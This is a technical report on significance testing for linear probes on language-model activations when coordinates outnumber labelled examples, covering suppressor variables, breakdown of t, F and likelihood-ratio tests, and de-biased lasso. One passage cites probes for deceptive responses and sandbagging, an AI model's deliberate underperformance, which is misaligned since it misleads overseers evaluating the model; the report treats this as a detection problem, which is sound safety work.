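# Significance tests on linear probes when activations have more dimensions than there are labelled examples

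## What a significance test on a linear probe asks

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts some property of an input from a neural network's internal activations. When a language model reads a sentence, each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers, called activations. For example, to investigate whether a layer carries information about the truth of a statement, a researcher might run statements with known truth values through the network without changing it, record one activation vector from that layer for each statement, and fit a linear regression or a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors. The length of each vector is the activation dimension, d, and the number of statements is the number of labelled examples, n.

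Researchers use significance tests to avoid mistaking an accident of the sample for a fact about the network. The standard t and F tests need more examples than coordinates, but probing datasets often have fewer. The running example in this report has d = 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, and n = 300 labelled examples, a typical number for a property that people have to judge by hand.

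The ratio of dimensions to examples is even higher in some recent papers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how models respond to awkward instructions, fitted probes with 8,192 inputs to 100 examples. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) trained probes on 100 to 400 examples. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, a method for fitting penalised probes, say that in work on language models the dimension is commonly comparable to or above the number of labels. But some studies also use larger training sets. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 32 to a million labels. Their simplest probe for a 7-billion-parameter model has 3,584 weights, so some of their training sets have fewer labels than weights and others have more. They had to build six new datasets to do this because the public ones were too easy or had too few labels.

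A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "no linear function of these activations predicts the label", and uses a rule that decides from the data whether to reject it. Rejecting a true null is a Type I error. A test is valid at level 5% if the probability of this error is at most 5% in every case where the null is true. Power is the probability of rejecting a null that is false. A test can be valid and still have little power. For example, a rule that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time is valid at level 5%, but its power is also 5%.

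A probe can fail to find bias because the test has low power, even when the model is biased. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, describe an auditor who checks a model for gender information. They measure success by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probe reaches 1.0. On a hundred sentences that seldom mention gender, it reaches only 0.55 with the same model. With equal classes, the AUC of a hundred fresh sentences has a standard deviation of about 0.058 by chance alone, so 0.55 is within one standard deviation of chance. Hai and Li recommend that the auditor call this result "underpowered", not "unbiased". Their approximate formula implies that, with 300 sentences and two groups one standard deviation apart along the best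 possible direction, a test at the 5% level reaches 80% power only if about 29% of the sentences carry a gender marker. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, applies the same caution to a null result of his own. He looked for traces of a path that a model had not chosen and got a decoding accuracy of 0.521 with p = 0.18, but did not conclude that the traces were absent.

### The coefficient vector

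To say what a test is about, one needs a quantity that exists apart from any sample. Let x be the activation vector and y the label, each with its population mean subtracted. The covariance matrix of the activations is Σ = E[xxᵀ], where E stands for an average over the whole population of inputs. Its inverse, Ω = Σ⁻¹, is the precision matrix. The coefficient vector β is the vector b that minimises the mean squared error E[(y − xᵀb)²]. Setting the derivative to zero gives E[x(y − xᵀβ)] = 0, hence Σβ = E[xy], and so

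β = Ω E[xy].

This derivation requires only that the variances are finite and Σ is invertible. The label doesn't have to be a linear function of the activations. β is still the best linear predictor of the label when the label is binary or depends on the activations nonlinearly. The residual y − xᵀβ is uncorrelated with every coordinate of x by construction, but for a binary label it is not normally distributed, and its variance generally changes with x.

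If a yes/no label is coded as 0 or 1 and π is the share of ones, E[xy] is π(1 − π) times the difference between the two classes' mean activations. So β is Ω applied to that difference, up to scale. Some researchers leave out Ω, as in the "mass-mean" probe used in Li and Kim (2026), *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, which is the raw difference of means. Logistic regression, the most common choice in probing papers, has its own coefficients, but its population direction agrees with β when the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. Hai and Li's best direction for that case is also the inverse covariance times the difference of means.

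β is not the set of weights that comes out of the software. Those are an estimate, which would differ on another 300 examples. β also belongs to a particular population of inputs. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) has a case where this matters a good deal. A probe trained on one collection of deceptive and honest responses reached an AUC of only 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A probe trained on sandbagging examples, inside a 100-dimensional subspace of the activations, reached 0.869. The information was there, and the first population's weights were the wrong ones for reading it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, make the general point about the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Such a claim is well defined, they argue, only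 once someone has fixed the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. A p-value for a probe needs the same four things.

### Three hypotheses that are easy to confuse

The global null is the hypothesis that β = 0. For a yes/no label, this means that the two classes have the same mean activation in all 4,096 coordinates. It is the null hypothesis for claims such as "this layer linearly encodes grammaticality". Li and Kim make such a claim about 25 language models. They train each probe on 1,600 sentences, score it on held-out sentences, repeat this 100 times, and compare the scores with those of probes trained on shuffled labels. They count a probe as successful only if it scores significantly higher than the shuffled-label probes and the difference is at least 5%.

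The global null can be true of a layer that contains a lot of information about the label, if that information is not linear. The result also depends on how the researcher defines the label. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a network trained on Othello game records. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right 62–75% of the time. When the researchers redefined the labels as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%.

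A false global null also doesn't mean that the network has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) passed 300 film-review sentences through a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, and a simple probe still predicted their sentiment with some success in cross-validation. Some of what such an exercise finds is luck from looking in many places. But a random network's activations still depend on the input words, and a probe can pick up on those. Rejecting the global null may therefore be correct here, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything in training.

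Under the coefficient null, one coefficient is zero (βⱼ = 0), or the weight along one direction v is zero (vᵀβ = 0). Rotating the axes so that v becomes the first one turns the second case into the first. The researcher has to choose the coordinate or direction in advance, because choosing it with the same labels used in the test makes the p-value invalid. For example, the null might be that coordinate 1,207 adds nothing to a linear prediction of the label once the other 4,095 are available. Anyone who claims that a particular neuron carries information found nowhere else in its layer is rejecting this null. Many uses of a probe's weights reject it implicitly. Gao and colleagues normalise the weights into a "concept vector" and add it to the activations to steer the model, which makes sense only if the individual weights are roughly right. This null is also harder to test than the global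 one, because the other 4,095 coefficients can take any values and a valid test has to control its error rate for all of them.

Another question is whether the fitted probe, with weights w, predicts new examples better than chance. This matters to anyone who wants to deploy a safety monitor. The covariance between the probe's score and the label is wᵀΣβ, so if the two correlate across the population, β cannot be zero and the global null is false. But β may be far from zero while 300 examples are too few to find a useful w. In Wu and Wei's results, a large probe that reads every layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separates true from false statements with an AUC of about 0.82 after a million labels. According to their fitted curve, the probe needs 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to that AUC, and with 300 labels its AUC would be about 0.51.

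Good prediction is weak evidence about a probe's individual coefficients. *From Behavior to Mechanism* split its 100 examples in half and fitted a direction to each half by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Each direction separated the examples in the other half well, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.91. Yet the cosine between the two directions was 0.29, where 1 would mean that they were identical, so the two probes had largely different weights.

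### Weights and associations

Suppose someone does manage to show that βⱼ is not zero. It is tempting to conclude that coordinate j is where the network keeps the label, and the conclusion does not follow. Take two coordinates,

x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e,

where y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and e is noise that has nothing to do with y. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the label exactly, so the best decoder is x₁ − x₂ and β = (1, −1). The formula agrees. The covariance with the label is E[xy] = (1, 0), and if the noise has variance σ², the first column of Ω is (1, −1) whatever σ² is. Coordinate x₂ has as large a weight as x₁ and is completely independent of the label. A test of β₂ = 0 with unlimited data would reject, and it would be right to, because x₂ really does improve the prediction. It does so by cancelling noise.

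The example comes from neuroimaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn against the common habit of treating a decoder's large weights as evidence of where a brain signal is. In their version, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. They point out that two non-zero weights establish only that the signal is present in at least one of the two channels, so a surgeon who cut where the weights were large could cut in the wrong place.

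An uninformative channel can get a large weight even without exact cancellation. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, it gets twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone correlates with the label at 0.83 and the uninformative one at 0.04, while the best combination reaches 0.92. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the general two-coordinate case with Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation s₁ in the informative coordinate and s₂ in the uninformative one, with correlation c between them, the optimal weight on the uninformative coordinate is −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight on the informative one, so any correlation makes it non-zero. Statisticians call such a coordinate a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example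 of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will use age to correct the reading.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. If we add a third coordinate, x₃, equal to x₁ plus independent noise, it is associated with the label but its coefficient is zero, because it adds no information about the label beyond what x₁ and x₂ provide.

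Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to distinguish filters from patterns. A filter, such as a probe, is a set of weights for reading a signal out of the data. A pattern describes how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. For a single filter w, the corresponding pattern is proportional to Σw. When w = β, the pattern is Σβ = E[xy], the covariance of each coordinate with the label. In the two-coordinate example it equals (1, 0), as it should. Brain researchers now routinely make this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because decoders also give weight to sources that only help cancel noise. In interpretability, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes a closely related distinction between linear representation, where features combine linearly to make up the activations, and linear accessibility, where a probe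 vector can read a feature back out.

The global null is the same for the pattern and for β, because with an invertible Σ the pattern is zero exactly when β is zero. For single coordinates and directions, a researcher has to decide which of the two the claim is about. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), for instance, found that one-dimensional directions kept essentially all the performance of a full 1,024-dimensional probe. This result concerns how well the projection vᵀx predicts the label by itself, so it bears on vᵀΣβ but doesn't determine vᵀβ. If the claim is only that a coordinate varies with the label, an ordinary comparison of two means is enough, however large d is, with a correction for the number of coordinates examined. The difficulties with d above n arise when the claim is about β.

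### What 300 examples leave open

The 300 activation vectors form the rows of a matrix X with 4,096 columns. A weight vector b that fits the labels perfectly has to satisfy Xb = y, where y is now the list of 300 labels. This is a system of 300 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the rows of X are linearly independent, a solution exists for any labels, real or shuffled, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the activations encode the labels. The solution is also never unique, because adding any vector v with Xv = 0 to b leaves the predictions on all 300 examples unchanged. These vectors form a space of 3,796 dimensions.

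Except in rare cases, some v in that space has a non-zero entry at coordinate 1,207. Adding multiples of v can give that coordinate any weight, positive, negative or zero, without changing the fit on any example. The 300 examples alone therefore cannot determine even the sign of β₁₂₀₇. In statistical terms, the sample does not identify it. Software still returns one answer because a penalty, not the labels, selects among the solutions that fit perfectly. Ridge regression with a vanishing penalty, for example, returns the shortest of them.

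β itself remains perfectly definite, as a fact about the population. To get at it, the researcher has to bring in something from outside the 300 examples. One option is an assumption about β, most often that it is sparse, with only a few non-zero coordinates. The other is knowledge of Σ.

The second option uses the formula β = Ω E[xy]. Let ωⱼ be row j of Ω, written as a column. If Σ is known, so is ωⱼ, and one can estimate βⱼ by averaging the 300 numbers (ωⱼᵀxᵢ)yᵢ. Each number has expectation βⱼ, so the estimate has the usual standard error of an average. For Gaussian activations, Bradic, Fan and Zhu (2018) show in *Testability of High-Dimensional Linear Models with Non-Sparse Structures* that the error of this estimate shrinks like 1/√n, regardless of d and of how many coordinates of β are non-zero, provided that the length of β and the eigenvalues of Σ stay within fixed bounds.

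This is possible even though the 300 inputs leave 3,796 dimensions unobserved, because chance decides which dimensions those are. If the activations are Gaussian with Σ equal to the identity matrix, they vary equally in every direction. The inputs then span a random 300-dimensional subspace, and the projection of β onto it is on average 300/4,096 of β, or about 7%. The shortest perfect solution is therefore 7% of β on average, and multiplying it by 13.7 corrects for the shrinkage. Finding the right factor, or the right matrix when Σ is not the identity, requires knowing how the activations are distributed.

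An unbiased estimate of a coefficient can still be too noisy to show that the coefficient is nonzero. With the same identity matrix and a label of variance 1, the standard error of each estimated coefficient is roughly 1/√300, or 0.058. If β explains half the variance of the label and is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, each coefficient has a magnitude of about 0.011, a fifth of its standard error. A test of any one coefficient would be valid but would almost never detect an effect.

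All this assumes Σ is known. For d = 4,096, Σ has 8,390,656 distinct entries. The obvious substitute, the covariance matrix of the 300 activation vectors, has rank at most 300, so it has no inverse.

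## Why t and F tests break down when dimensions outnumber examples

The textbook tests depend on that missing inverse. They start from the model y = Xβ + e, where y is the list of n labels, X holds the activations, and e is a list of independent normal errors with the same variance σ², unrelated to the activations. If n is larger than d and the columns of X are linearly independent, the least-squares estimate of β is

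b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The matrix XᵀX is n times the sample covariance of the activations. The fit leaves a residual sum of squares, RSS = ‖y − Xb‖², which gives an estimate of the noise variance, s² = RSS/(n − d). The t statistic for the coefficient null βⱼ = 0 is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error:

tⱼ = bⱼ / (s √[(XᵀX)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ).

The F statistic for the global null compares the squared size of the fit, per weight, with the noise variance:

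F = (‖Xb‖² / d) / s².

The divisor n − d, called the residual degrees of freedom, corrects for the noise that the fit absorbs. Least squares projects the n labels onto the d-dimensional space that the columns of X span. The noise spreads evenly over all n dimensions, so the residuals keep only (n − d)/n of it on average. Under the null, tⱼ follows a t distribution with n − d degrees of freedom, and F follows an F distribution with d and n − d degrees of freedom. Li, Kim and Wei (2020) state the F result in *Randomized tests for high-dimensional regression* before explaining why the test stops working in high dimensions.

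Both statistics fail at d = n. The columns of X then span all n dimensions, the fit is perfect, and s² is zero divided by zero. In the running example, n − d is −3,796, and XᵀX has no inverse, so the standard errors don't exist. A pseudoinverse gives the shortest b that fits perfectly, but RSS is still zero, so there is no estimate of the noise to compare the weights with. Most software also fits an intercept, which uses one more degree of freedom, so in practice the tests already fail at d = n − 1.

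### Power runs out before d reaches n

A researcher can compute the t and F statistics when there are slightly more examples than coordinates. If the errors are normal, the F test keeps its 5% level exactly, but it loses almost all its power.

*The relative effects of dimensionality and multiplicity of hypotheses on the F-test* (Steinberger, 2016) derives an approximation that quantifies this loss. If the activations are Gaussian, the F statistic approximately follows a noncentral F distribution, which is the F distribution shifted upwards by a real effect. For the global null, the size of the shift depends on Δ(n − 1), where Δ is the variance that β explains divided by the noise variance. The table applies this approximation to 300 examples and a β that explains a fifth of the label's variance, so Δ = 0.25.

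| Coordinates (d) | Residual degrees of freedom | F needed to reject at 5% | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 269 | 1.5 | over 99% |
| 150 | 149 | 1.3 | 80% |
| 270 | 29 | 1.7 | 20% |
| 290 | 9 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 297 | 2 | 19.5 | 6% |

The effect is equally strong in every row. At d = 297, it raises the average numerator of F to only about 1.25 times the noise variance, because the same signal is averaged over ten times as many weights as in the first row. Also, s² has only two degrees of freedom and varies so much that F must exceed 19.5 to be significant. *Scalar-Invariant Test for High-Dimensional Regression Coefficients* (2015) gives the variability of s² as a reason for the loss of power, citing earlier work by Zhong and Chen.

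The t test for a single coefficient also loses power. In Steinberger's approximation, the shift for one coefficient is βⱼ²/(σ²Ωⱼⱼ) multiplied by n − d. This multiplier is close to n when there are few coordinates, but with 300 examples and 270 coordinates, the effective sample size is only about 30. Still, a test of a few coefficients has more power than a test of all of them when the tested coefficients explain the same amount of variance. Steinberger confirmed this in simulations with 100 examples and 60 coordinates, where a test of four coefficients had visibly more power than a test of fifty.

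These results don't depend much on the errors being normal. In the same simulations, F stayed close to its theoretical null distribution with heavy-tailed or skewed errors, even with samples as small as 50. So when d is below n, the main problem with the F test is that it misses real effects.

### Yes/no labels

Logistic regression models the probability of a "yes" as 1/(1 + exp(−a − xᵀw)), with an intercept a and weights w, and the standard estimate is the pair (a, w) that maximises the likelihood of the labels. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some hyperplane has all the "yes" examples on one side and all the "no" examples on the other. Then some a and w make a + xᵀw positive for every "yes" and negative for every "no". Doubling this a and w repeatedly moves every fitted probability closer to its label and raises the likelihood each time. The likelihood approaches 1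 but never reaches it, so the maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't exist.

A linear probe can almost certainly separate 300 examples in 4,096 dimensions, however they are labelled. If the number of examples n is at most d + 1, where d is the number of dimensions, and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane and so on), a linear function can fit any labels exactly.

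A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the count for larger n. Of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of n points in general position, a hyperplane can separate

2 [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)],

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. This is all of them up to n = d + 1 and exactly half of them at n = 2(d + 1). For d = 4,096, the halfway point is 8,194 examples. The change around it is abrupt: a hyperplane can separate about 98% of random labellings of 8,000 points, but only about 1% of random labellings of 8,400. Labels that really do depend on the activations are easier to separate, so the estimate may not exist even with more examples than that.

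Both of the usual tests break down when the data are separable. The Wald test, like the t test, divides a coefficient by its standard error. If d is below n but the data are separable, the coefficients grow with every step of the fitting algorithm, while their standard errors grow exponentially faster. The ratio therefore shrinks towards zero, and the reported p-value depends on when the algorithm stopped. If d is above n, the standard errors are undefined at every step, because the matrix that must be inverted to compute them is singular.

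The likelihood-ratio test takes twice the difference between the best log-likelihoods with and without the tested coefficients, and compares it with a chi-squared distribution. Under separation, the log-likelihood of the full model can get arbitrarily close to zero. For 300 balanced labels, the statistic for the global null is then 2 × 300 × log 2, or about 416, whether the labels are real or shuffled. The chi-squared distribution with 4,096 degrees of freedom has a mean of 4,096, so the p-value is practically 1. A test of coordinate 1,207 alone is also uninformative, because the other 4,095 coordinates still separate the labels perfectly, which makes the statistic zero for every dataset.

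Gao and colleagues checked how often real probing data are linearly separable. They trained a linear support vector machine, with a heavy penalty on errors, on each of the 168 combinations of six datasets and 28 layers. It classified every training example correctly in 152 combinations (90.5%). The count ranged from 22 of 28 layers on CounterFact, a set of true and false factual statements, to all 28 on a set of sarcastic and ordinary headlines. A perceptron, a simpler algorithm for finding a separating hyperplane, succeeded in 144 combinations. Gao and colleagues treat the result as a diagnostic because some runs ended with convergence warnings. But a linear classifier that makes no training errors shows that the data are separable, so the warnings matter mainly for the other 16 combinations, some of which may also be separable.

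Perfect separation of the training data is weak evidence that a probe will classify new examples well. On Common, a dataset of common-knowledge claims, 24 of the 28 layers were separable. Yet the probes that Gao and colleagues trained on the best layer of each of six models classified only 72–75% of new claims correctly.

Standardising or rotating the activations can't restore the estimate, because one-to-one affine maps preserve separability, as Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*. A ridge penalty makes the solution finite, which is one of Gao and colleagues' reasons for using one. But the penalised weights are biased, and the Wald and likelihood-ratio formulas don't account for that bias.

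In logistic regression, the likelihood-ratio test can produce too many false positives even when the estimate exists and d is well below n. Sur, Chen and Candès, in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression Is Asymptotically a Rescaled Chi-Square* (2019), studied Gaussian inputs with labels unrelated to them, as d and n grow together at a fixed ratio. For any ratio d/n between 0 and 1/2, they proved that the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution multiplied by a factor greater than 1. At d/n = 0.3, which for d = 4,096 means more than 13,600 labelled examples, the factor is about 1.5. A test of one coefficient then rejects a true null about 11% of the time at a nominal 5% level, and about 0.7% of the time at a nominal 0.1% level. The F test, by contrast, keeps its level but loses power as d approaches n.

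### Selecting coordinates first

A researcher could instead reduce the 4,096 coordinates to a manageable number and then run an ordinary test, but whether this works depends on how they choose the smaller set.

Suppose a researcher picks the coordinate that correlates most strongly with the label, then runs a t test on it using the same 300 examples. If the label is unrelated to all the activations and the coordinates are independent, the median p-value is 0.00017, because the test doesn't account for the coordinate having been chosen from 4,096 candidates. The problem gets worse if the researcher keeps more coordinates. The 20 best of 4,096 pure-noise coordinates together explain about 40% of the label's variance in the sample, and their F statistic is about 10, well above the 1.6 needed to reject. Correlations among real activations reduce the effective number of candidates and make these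 figures less extreme, but the p-values are still invalid. They are also invalid if the researcher runs the lasso and then fits an ordinary regression on the coordinates it keeps, using the same examples.

The simpler of the two standard fixes is to select coordinates on one half of the examples and test them on the other half. The other is selective inference, which adjusts the null distribution to account for the selection. *A Flexible Framework for Hypothesis Testing in High-dimensions* (Javanmard and Lee, 2019) lists exact tests of this kind for coefficients that the lasso selects, and extensions to other selection rules, including screening by correlation.

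However, a t test on the selected coordinates tests a different null hypothesis, that a coefficient is zero in the best linear predictor using only those coordinates. The coefficients of that predictor generally differ from the corresponding entries of β. In the earlier example, x₃ was a noisy copy of x₁ and had a coefficient of zero in β. If x₃ is the only coordinate selected, its coefficient is positive because it is correlated with x₁, which has been left out. A valid test would reject the null, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude that x₃ adds information beyond the rest of the layer.

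The same is true of a small set of coordinates that the researcher fixed in advance. Leaving out the other coordinates also creates a technical problem, because their effects move into the error term, which may then depend on the coordinates that remain. Steinberger conjectures that the F test is still approximately valid for most such subsets when the full dimension is much larger than the subset, and gives supporting arguments but no proof.

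### Ridge regression with "effective degrees of freedom"

Ridge regression can use all 4,096 coordinates because it replaces (XᵀX)⁻¹ with (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, which exists for any positive penalty λ. The fitted values are Hy, where H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ. In ordinary least squares, the trace of H equals the number of weights, so statisticians call the trace of the ridge version the effective degrees of freedom. Because this number is always below n, the F statistic can be computed with it in place of d, but the p-value from the usual F distribution is then not valid in general.

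A simple case shows how badly this can go wrong. Let the 300 activation vectors be orthogonal and equally long, which is roughly what happens with independent coordinates when d is far above n. Ridge regression then shrinks every label by the same factor c, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on λ. The fitted values are cy, the residuals are (1 − c)y, and the effective degrees of freedom are 300c. Substituting these gives

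F = [c²‖y‖² / 300c] / [(1 − c)²‖y‖² / 300(1 − c)] = c/(1 − c).

The labels cancel out of F. With a light penalty, such that c = 0.9, F is 9 for every possible labelling and the test always rejects. With a heavier penalty, such that c = 0.5, F is 1 and the test never rejects. Real activation vectors are not exactly orthogonal, so F would vary somewhat with the labels, but it still wouldn't follow the F distribution used to compute the p-value.

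The ridge estimate of a single coefficient βⱼ is also biased. Given the activations, its expected value is a weighted sum of all the entries of β, so it is generally not zero when βⱼ is zero. For example, suppose the activations have independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance, d = 4,096, n = 300, and β explains half the variance of the label. As the penalty approaches zero, the other coefficients' contribution to the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.93 standard errors. Even a researcher who knew the noise variance exactly would then reject a true null hypothesis that βⱼ = 0 about 15% of the time at a nominal 5% level. A valid test based on ridge regression must remove or bound this bias.

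### Reducing the dimension without the labels

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A researcher can compute the first k of them from the 300 activation vectors, with k well below 300, and run an F test on the k component scores. This is a valid test of the global null because the directions depend only on X. If the labels are normal noise unrelated to X, the F statistic has its usual distribution for any k directions that X determines. For yes/no labels, this holds approximately when k is small. But k must also be chosen without looking at the labels, because trying several values and reporting the smallest p-value is selection again.

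The same reasoning underlies the "sketched" F test of Li and colleagues, who multiply the activations by a random d × k matrix S and run an F test on the result. In their simulations with 50 examples and 500 coordinates, the test rejected a true global null in 3.0–5.4% of runs at a nominal 5% level. In the runs with a false null, β was not sparse, and the test failed to reject the null in at most 14.4% of them.

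The sketched test actually tests whether SᵀΣβ = 0, meaning that the k projected activations have no covariance with the label. This is true for every S if β is zero, so a rejection is evidence against the global null. A failure to reject may only mean that the projection lost the signal. Principal components have the same limitation. If the k directions are the leading eigenvectors of Σ, the test can detect only the part of β that lies along them, so it has no power when the label depends only on directions in which the activations vary little.

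The test's remaining power depends on how much of the label's variance the k projected coordinates can explain. Li and colleagues recommend k = n/2 when nothing is known about Σ. If all directions have equal variance, a random projection from 4,096 dimensions to 150 keeps on average 3.7% of the variance that β explains. With 300 examples, the power is then only about 8%, even when β explains half the label's variance. If 20 leading components explain a tenth of the label's variance, an F test on those components has about 95% power. The method therefore works well when the activations vary mostly in a few directions and the signal lies in those directions.

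None of this gives a valid test for an individual coordinate. You can convert the weights on the k components back into 4,096 weights, but these estimate the projection of β onto the k directions. Coordinate 1,207 of that projection can be far from zero even when β₁₂₀₇ is zero, because the projection mixes in the other coefficients, as ridge regression does.

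## How de-biased estimation produces a p-value

A valid test of coordinate 1,207 needs an estimate of β₁₂₀₇ whose error has a known distribution. De-biased estimation provides one when β is sparse, meaning that only k of its coordinates are non-zero. It starts from a sparse estimate of β, adds a correction computed from the residuals, and compares the result with a normal distribution. The model is again y = Xβ + e, with independent normal errors of variance σ². For simplicity, suppose every coordinate of the activations has variance 1.

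### The lasso and its bias

The standard sparse estimate is the lasso, the vector b̂ that minimises

‖y − Xb‖²/(2n) + λ(|b₁| + … + |b_d|).

The penalty λ is usually a multiple of σ√(ln d / n), because chance covariances between the coordinates and the errors can reach roughly that size. With 300 examples and 4,096 coordinates unrelated to the errors, the largest sample covariance is about σ√(2 ln d / n), or 0.24σ. A penalty above that level keeps nearly all the irrelevant coordinates out of the fit.

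The penalty also shrinks the real coefficients. If the columns of X were orthogonal, which is possible only when d is at most n, the lasso would move each least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ, and set it to zero if it was smaller than λ. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.24, estimates of 0.50 and 0.10 would become 0.26 and 0. The shift of 0.24 is about four times the standard error of an average over 300 examples, which is 0.058. Javanmard and Montanari (2014), in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*, prove that the lasso's bias can be of order σ√(log d / n) even when the coordinates are uncorrelated. That is √(log d) times the usual sampling error, σ/√n.

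The shape of the lasso's sampling distribution also makes testing difficult. When a true coefficient is small, the lasso estimates it as exactly zero in many samples and as a shrunken non-zero number in the others, so the estimate's distribution has a spike at zero. The height of the spike and the location of the rest of the distribution depend on Σ and on the other coefficients, which are unknown. Dividing a lasso estimate by a standard error therefore doesn't give a usable test statistic.

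### Adding back what the penalty removed

The formula β = Ω E[xy] suggests a correction. If we treat b̂ as fixed, β − b̂ is the coefficient vector for predicting what the lasso has left over, so

β − b̂ = Ω E[x(y − xᵀb̂)].

Replacing the expectation with an average over the sample, and Ω with some approximation M, gives an estimate of the lasso's error. Adding this to b̂ gives the de-biased estimator:

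b̃ = b̂ + M Xᵀ(y − Xb̂)/n.

The penalty leaves some signal in the residuals. At the lasso solution, the sample covariance between the residuals and each coordinate with a non-zero coefficient has magnitude exactly λ and the same sign as the coefficient. The correction uses this leftover covariance to undo the shrinkage. When d is below n and M is the inverse of the sample covariance matrix, b̃ is the least-squares estimate, as Cai, Guo and Xia (2023) point out in *Statistical Inference and Large-scale Multiple Testing for High-dimensional Regression Models*.

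Some papers call b̃ the "de-sparsified lasso" because almost none of its coordinates are zero. Each coordinate estimates its own coefficient well, but the whole vector is a poor estimate of β, so b̃ is useful for testing but would make a bad probe. With uncorrelated coordinates, each has a variance of about σ²/300, so the total squared error over 4,096 coordinates is about 13.7σ².

### Approximating the precision matrix

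A test of coordinate j uses only row j of M. There are two common ways to compute it.

Zhang and Zhang proposed nodewise regression, and van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues built on their approach in *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models* (2013). Let γ be the coefficients of the best linear predictor of coordinate j from the other 4,095, and let τ² be the variance it leaves unexplained. Row j of Ω then has 1/τ² in position j and −γₗ/τ² in every other position l, so we can estimate the row by regressing column j of X on the remaining columns. These columns outnumber the examples, so this regression also uses the lasso. It works well if row j of Ω is sparse, which means that a few other coordinates are enough to predict coordinate j.

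Let z be the list of 300 residuals from this regression, xⱼ column j, and X₋ⱼ the other columns. Some algebra turns the de-biased estimate into

b̃ⱼ = zᵀ(y − X₋ⱼb̂₋ⱼ) / zᵀxⱼ.

The numerator subtracts what the other coordinates predict from the labels, then takes the inner product of the result with z, the part of coordinate j that the other coordinates don't predict. In ordinary least squares, z is orthogonal to every column of X₋ⱼ, so errors in b̂₋ⱼ don't affect b̃ⱼ. In the running example, the other 4,095 columns span all 300 dimensions, so the only z orthogonal to all of them is zero. The lasso penalty leaves a non-zero z that is nearly orthogonal to each column, so a small fraction of the errors in b̂₋ⱼ carries over into b̃ⱼ.

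Javanmard and Montanari's method doesn't try to estimate Ω. Let Σ̂ = XᵀX/n be the sample covariance and eⱼ the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Their row m is the solution of an optimisation problem:

minimise mᵀΣ̂m, subject to every entry of Σ̂m − eⱼ being at most μ in absolute value.

The quantity mᵀΣ̂m determines the variance of b̃ⱼ, and the constraint limits its bias. The constraint generally can't be met with μ = 0, because Σ̂ has rank 300. In simulations, Javanmard and Montanari set μ to 2√(log d / n), which would be 0.33 in the running example. They prove that if μ is a large enough multiple of √(log d / n), the true row of Ω satisfies the constraint with high probability, so a solution usually exists. If there is none, their algorithm replaces M with the identity matrix, which amounts to treating the coordinates as uncorrelated. The p-values then have no guarantee,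 so a researcher should check whether this has happened. The advantage over nodewise regression is that Ω doesn't have to be sparse.

### The normal term and the remainder

Substituting y = Xβ + e into the formula for b̃ splits its error into two parts:

b̃ − β = M Xᵀe/n + (MΣ̂ − I)(β − b̂).

The p-value comes from the first part. M depends on the activations but not on the labels, so for given activations this part is a fixed linear combination of normal errors. Its jth coordinate is normal with mean zero and variance σ²mᵀΣ̂m/n, where m is row j of M. If the errors aren't normal, a central limit theorem gives the same result approximately, provided no single example has too much influence. Javanmard and Montanari add a constraint on the entries of Xm to prevent such influence.

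The second part, the remainder, is bias. It would vanish if MΣ̂ were the identity matrix or if the lasso were exactly right. Neither is the case, but the two errors multiply. The remainder in coordinate j is at most

(largest entry of |Σ̂m − eⱼ|) × (sum of the absolute errors in b̂).

The first factor is of order √(log d / n), by the construction of m. Standard results on the lasso put the second at order kσ√(log d / n), because each of the k real coefficients contributes an error of about the size of the penalty. The product is of order kσ log d / n. The normal part has a standard deviation of order σ/√n, so the ratio of bias to noise is of order k log d / √n. This ratio is small when

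k ≪ √n / log d.

For d = 4,096, log d is 8.3, so √n / log d is about 2 for 300 examples and about 4 for 1,000. The condition requires k to be well below these values, which allows hardly any non-zero coefficients. Raising √n / log d to 20 would take about 28,000 labelled examples.

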